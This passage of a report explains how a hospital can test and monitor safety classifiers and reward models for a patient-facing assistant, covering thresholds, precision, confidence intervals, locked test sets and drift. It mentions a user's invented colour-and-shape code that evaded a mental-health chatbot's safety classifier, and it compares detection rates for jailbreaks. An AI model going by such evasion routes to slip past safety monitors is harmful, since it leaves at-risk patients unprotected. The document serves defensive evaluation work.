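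Real messages also contain language that test writers would not think of. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. One user invented a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for the level of risk. Ash's safety classifier missed later messages that used only the code, although the chatbot itself interpreted them correctly and gave crisis information.

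The ordinary messages should be real patient messages, not exam questions like those in Li and colleagues' MedHarm test. Clinicians can label only the ones the classifier flags, rather than all 4,000, because nearly all the others are safe.

The hospital then splits each kind of message in half, using one half to choose the threshold and setting the other aside for the final test. Messages from the same patient, or variants of the same written case, must stay in the same half. Someone outside the development team should hold the test half so that the team can't fit the classifier to it.

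*CareGraph* (2026), a system that analyses personal health data, locked its safety test before tuning its rules, but its developers wrote the 39 test examples themselves and had no independent expert labels. Only 20 are unsafe, so even a perfect score would be compatible with missing one unsafe message in seven.

A hospital that trains its own classifier can use leave-one-dataset-out testing before this stage, and one that uses a policy-conditioned classifier should also run the rule-deletion test.

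### What happens when unsafe messages are rare

Suppose the assistant receives 100,000 messages, 100 of them unsafe, and the hospital is considering two classifiers, A and B. A's rates are close to those that Li and colleagues measured for Granite Guardian, and B's are close to those they measured for OpenAI's moderation endpoint.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 97% | 46% |
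| False positive rate | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| Unsafe messages caught | 97 | 46 |
| Unsafe messages missed | 3 | 54 |
| False alarms | 3,796 | 200 |
| Precision | 2.5% | 19% |

About 39 of every 40 flags from classifier A are wrong, even though it wrongly flags fewer than 4% of safe messages. Classifier B's flags are more often right, but it misses more than half of the unsafe messages.

The better choice depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. Classifier A catches 51 more unsafe messages but raises 3,596 more false alarms, or about 71 for each extra catch, so it is better if one miss is worse than 71 false alarms. If a nurse spends two minutes checking each flag, each extra catch takes about 2 hours and 20 minutes of work, which seems reasonable for a possible overdose. Blocking the answer to every flagged message is much harder to justify, because each extra catch would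 leave about 71 patients with legitimate questions unanswered, some of whom may need urgent advice.

Precision also changes with the share of unsafe messages. The automated judge used in the audit flagged 11 of 600 random conversations. Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians review all 600 without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the clinicians found a risk of suicide or self-harm in six of the 11 and in none of the others. The judge's precision was therefore 55% when 1% of conversations involved risk. If only 0.1% did, its precision would be about 11% at the same recall and false positive rate.

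### How much a small test can show

In Gehrmann and colleagues' financial study, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma flagged none of the 649 ordinary business queries with their default prompts. Their actual false positive rates could still be above zero. If the actual rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n queries is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. By this "rule of three", the 95% upper confidence limit for 649 queries is about 0.46%, or 460 false alarms per 100,000 safe messages.

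Classifier B's 0.2% false-alarm rate is also uncertain because it comes from two false alarms in 1,000 questions. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.7%. Across that interval, with recall fixed at 46%, precision in the hospital example could be from 6% to 66%.

The table gives 95% intervals for some other results. The first comes from Stamatis and colleagues, and the others are invented.

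| Result | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 unsafe conversations caught | 100% | 54–100% |
| 190 of 200 unsafe messages caught | 95% | 91–97% |
| 20 of 2,000 ordinary messages flagged | 1.0% | 0.6–1.5% |
| 133 of 156 answer pairs ranked correctly | 85% | 79–90% |

A low upper limit on a system's overall failure rate can be falsely reassuring when few conversations involve risk. In all six conversations with confirmed risk, Ash gave the user crisis information. Stamatis and colleagues found no failures among the 600 conversations and calculate that the system fails in at most 0.5% of all conversations. But only 1% of conversations involved any risk, so this limit would allow the system to fail in half of those. They acknowledge that the sample is too small to detect rare failures.

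When two models judge the same items, the hospital should compare them on the items that only one of them gets right. Suppose one reward model ranks 133 of 156 pairs correctly and another ranks 125, with 16 pairs that only the first gets right and 8 that only the second does. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 15% of the time, so the five-percentage-point difference in accuracy is weak evidence that the first model is better.

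### Choosing a threshold

A threshold set on general data can produce a very different false positive rate in a clinic. Fomin tested a probe at the same threshold of 0.5 on five harmless datasets, each left out of its training. The probe flagged 0.4% of one collection of everyday instructions, 2.0% to 7.6% of three other collections, and 17.4% of office emails. A clinic's ordinary messages mention overdoses, bleeding and sedatives, so they could easily score higher than general chat.

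The hospital should therefore set the threshold on its own messages. Suppose its staff can check 1,000 false alarms per 100,000 messages, or about 1%. The hospital picks the threshold that flags 20 of the 2,000 ordinary messages in the first half of the test data, then measures recall on the 200 harmful messages in that half. If recall is too low, the hospital needs a better classifier or more staff to check flags. Otherwise, it runs the classifier on the locked half with the same threshold and reports those results.

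Staff time also affected the choice of threshold in the Ash audit. The automated judge evaluated each conversation four times. In the September 2025 sample, clinicians reviewed all 276 conversations that the judge had flagged at least once and the safety classifier had missed, and found real risk in 45. Stamatis and colleagues could not sustain this workload, so for the December sample they required at least three flags out of four. Clinicians reviewed 68 conversations from that sample and found real risk in 35. The stricter threshold probably missed little, since none of the 318 September conversations with only one or two flags involved risk without crisis information.

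A classifier whose threshold is set to keep false alarms low can miss many real cases. *CLARITY* (2025) describes an emergency detector for a medical chatbot, tested on 682 chats labelled by three physicians. Its developers chose the threshold to minimise false alarms, and report a precision of 0.72, a false positive rate of 0.02 and an F1 of 0.59. The precision and F1 imply a recall of about 50%, so the detector missed roughly half of the emergencies. The system also shows every user a questionnaire about warning signs, which may catch some of the emergencies the detector misses.

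The best threshold is an estimate that depends on which responses were labelled. In *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models* (2026), researchers chose a threshold of 0.85 using 200 responses labelled by clinicians. They then drew 10,000 samples of 200 from those responses, allowing repeats, and found the best threshold for each. The 95% interval was 0.83 to 0.87. A hospital can do the same with its own labelled responses, and label more if the interval is wide.

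### Comparing classifiers at the same false positive rate

Any classifier with an adjustable threshold can catch more unsafe messages by flagging more messages overall. To compare two classifiers fairly, a developer should set their thresholds so that both flag the same share of ordinary messages, then compare recall. Fomin's jailbreak results show how much this matching matters.

| Classifier | False positive rate | Jailbreaks caught |
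|---|---|---|
| Probe, default threshold | 6.8% | 71.2% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.4% | 48.5% |
| Probe, matched to PromptGuard 2 | 0.4% | 20.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 28.9% |
| Probe, matched to Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 55.6% |

At the same false positive rate, the probe catches fewer than half as many jailbreaks as PromptGuard 2, although it seems much better at its default threshold. It keeps its advantage over Llama Guard 3 when their false positive rates are matched, catching nearly twice as many jailbreaks.

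Classifiers A and B in the hospital example have different false positive rates, so their figures do not show which better distinguishes safe messages from unsafe ones. The hospital could raise A's threshold until A flags only 0.2% of ordinary messages, then check whether it still catches more than 46% of the unsafe ones. If a classifier gives a label but no score, the hospital can adjust the other classifiers' thresholds to match that classifier's false positive rate.

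### Additional checks for a reward model

Testing a reward model also requires local questions, expert labels and a locked test set. The hospital should measure how often two clinicians prefer the same answer.

A generative reward model that reads two answers together may favour whichever comes first, so the hospital should test it on every pair in both orders. Suppose it is right in both orders on 110 of 156 pairs, wrong in both on 16, and right in only one order on 30. Its accuracy averaged over the two orders is 80%, but it is right in both orders on only 71% of pairs. Discriminative models that score each answer separately don't need this check.

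Because length can also inflate accuracy, the test should include pairs of nearly equal length and pairs in which the better answer is shorter. A reward model that always picks the longer answer would score about 50% on the first group and 0% on the second.

The last check is whether the reward model selects better answers. In the Chinese legal test with four answers per question, the best selector improved the average score by only about three points. The hospital could generate four answers to each of 200 patient questions and have the reward model pick one. Clinicians would then compare that answer with one chosen at random from the other three, without knowing which was which. If they preferred the reward model's choice for 120 of the 200 questions (60%), the 95% interval would be 53% to 67%, which is reasonable evidence of an improvement. With the same rate on only 100 questions, the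 interval would start at about 50%. The clinicians should also mark dangerous errors, since the better of two answers can still contain one.

An automated judge is a poor substitute for clinicians unless the hospital has checked it against their judgments. The main judge in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* rated 44% of 120 medical answers unsafe, while a majority of physicians rated 6.7% unsafe. It flagged every answer that the physician majority considered unsafe, but only 15% of its flags were correct. A reward model could look much better or worse under such a judge just because it triggered fewer or more false alarms.

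### Official guidance and monitoring

American guidance supports local testing but leaves most of the details to hospitals. In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published voluntary guidance called *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. It advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and whether they will tune or validate it on a sample that represents the place of use. It also advises hospitals to test tools regularly after launch, and more often if the tools inform clinical decisions. The section on monitoring sets no minimum sample size or accuracy.

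Hooper Lundy's *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care* (2026) describes a voluntary certification that the Joint Commission has since launched. The certification covers how hospitals monitor and validate AI, but 24x7 reports that it does not certify individual tools, so a certified hospital still has to show that its own classifier works.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and whether an assistant counts as one depends on its intended use. According to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, draft FDA guidance from January 2025 advises manufacturers to plan to monitor performance after launch. MedTech Dive reports that Tarver, the head of the FDA's device centre, said developers should validate algorithms in the population that will use them. The FDA may issue further guidance, since AI is among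 its priorities for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The UK government has accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on regulating healthcare AI (Robinson, 2026, *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*).

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), which is not guidance, explains why testing a system only before launch isn't enough. A system's accuracy can fall over time as patients, clinical practice or input data change, which is known as drift. Static benchmarks are not designed to predict how a system will behave under such changes.

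A simple check for drift is to track the share of messages that the classifier flags. If the hospital receives 10,000 messages a week and normally flags 1%, the weekly count will usually fall between 80 and 120 from random variation alone. The hospital should investigate a week with 180 flags, which might be due to a drug recall in the news or an upgrade by the vendor. It should also rerun the locked test after every upgrade or policy change, first relabelling any messages that a policy change affects.

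Recall can change even when the number of flags stays steady, and reading random unflagged messages is an inefficient way to find misses. Even classifier B would miss only 54 unsafe messages in 100,000, so clinicians would have to read nearly 2,000 unflagged messages to find one. They will usually find more by reading messages that scored just below the threshold and by following up incident reports. They can add any misses to the next version of the test.
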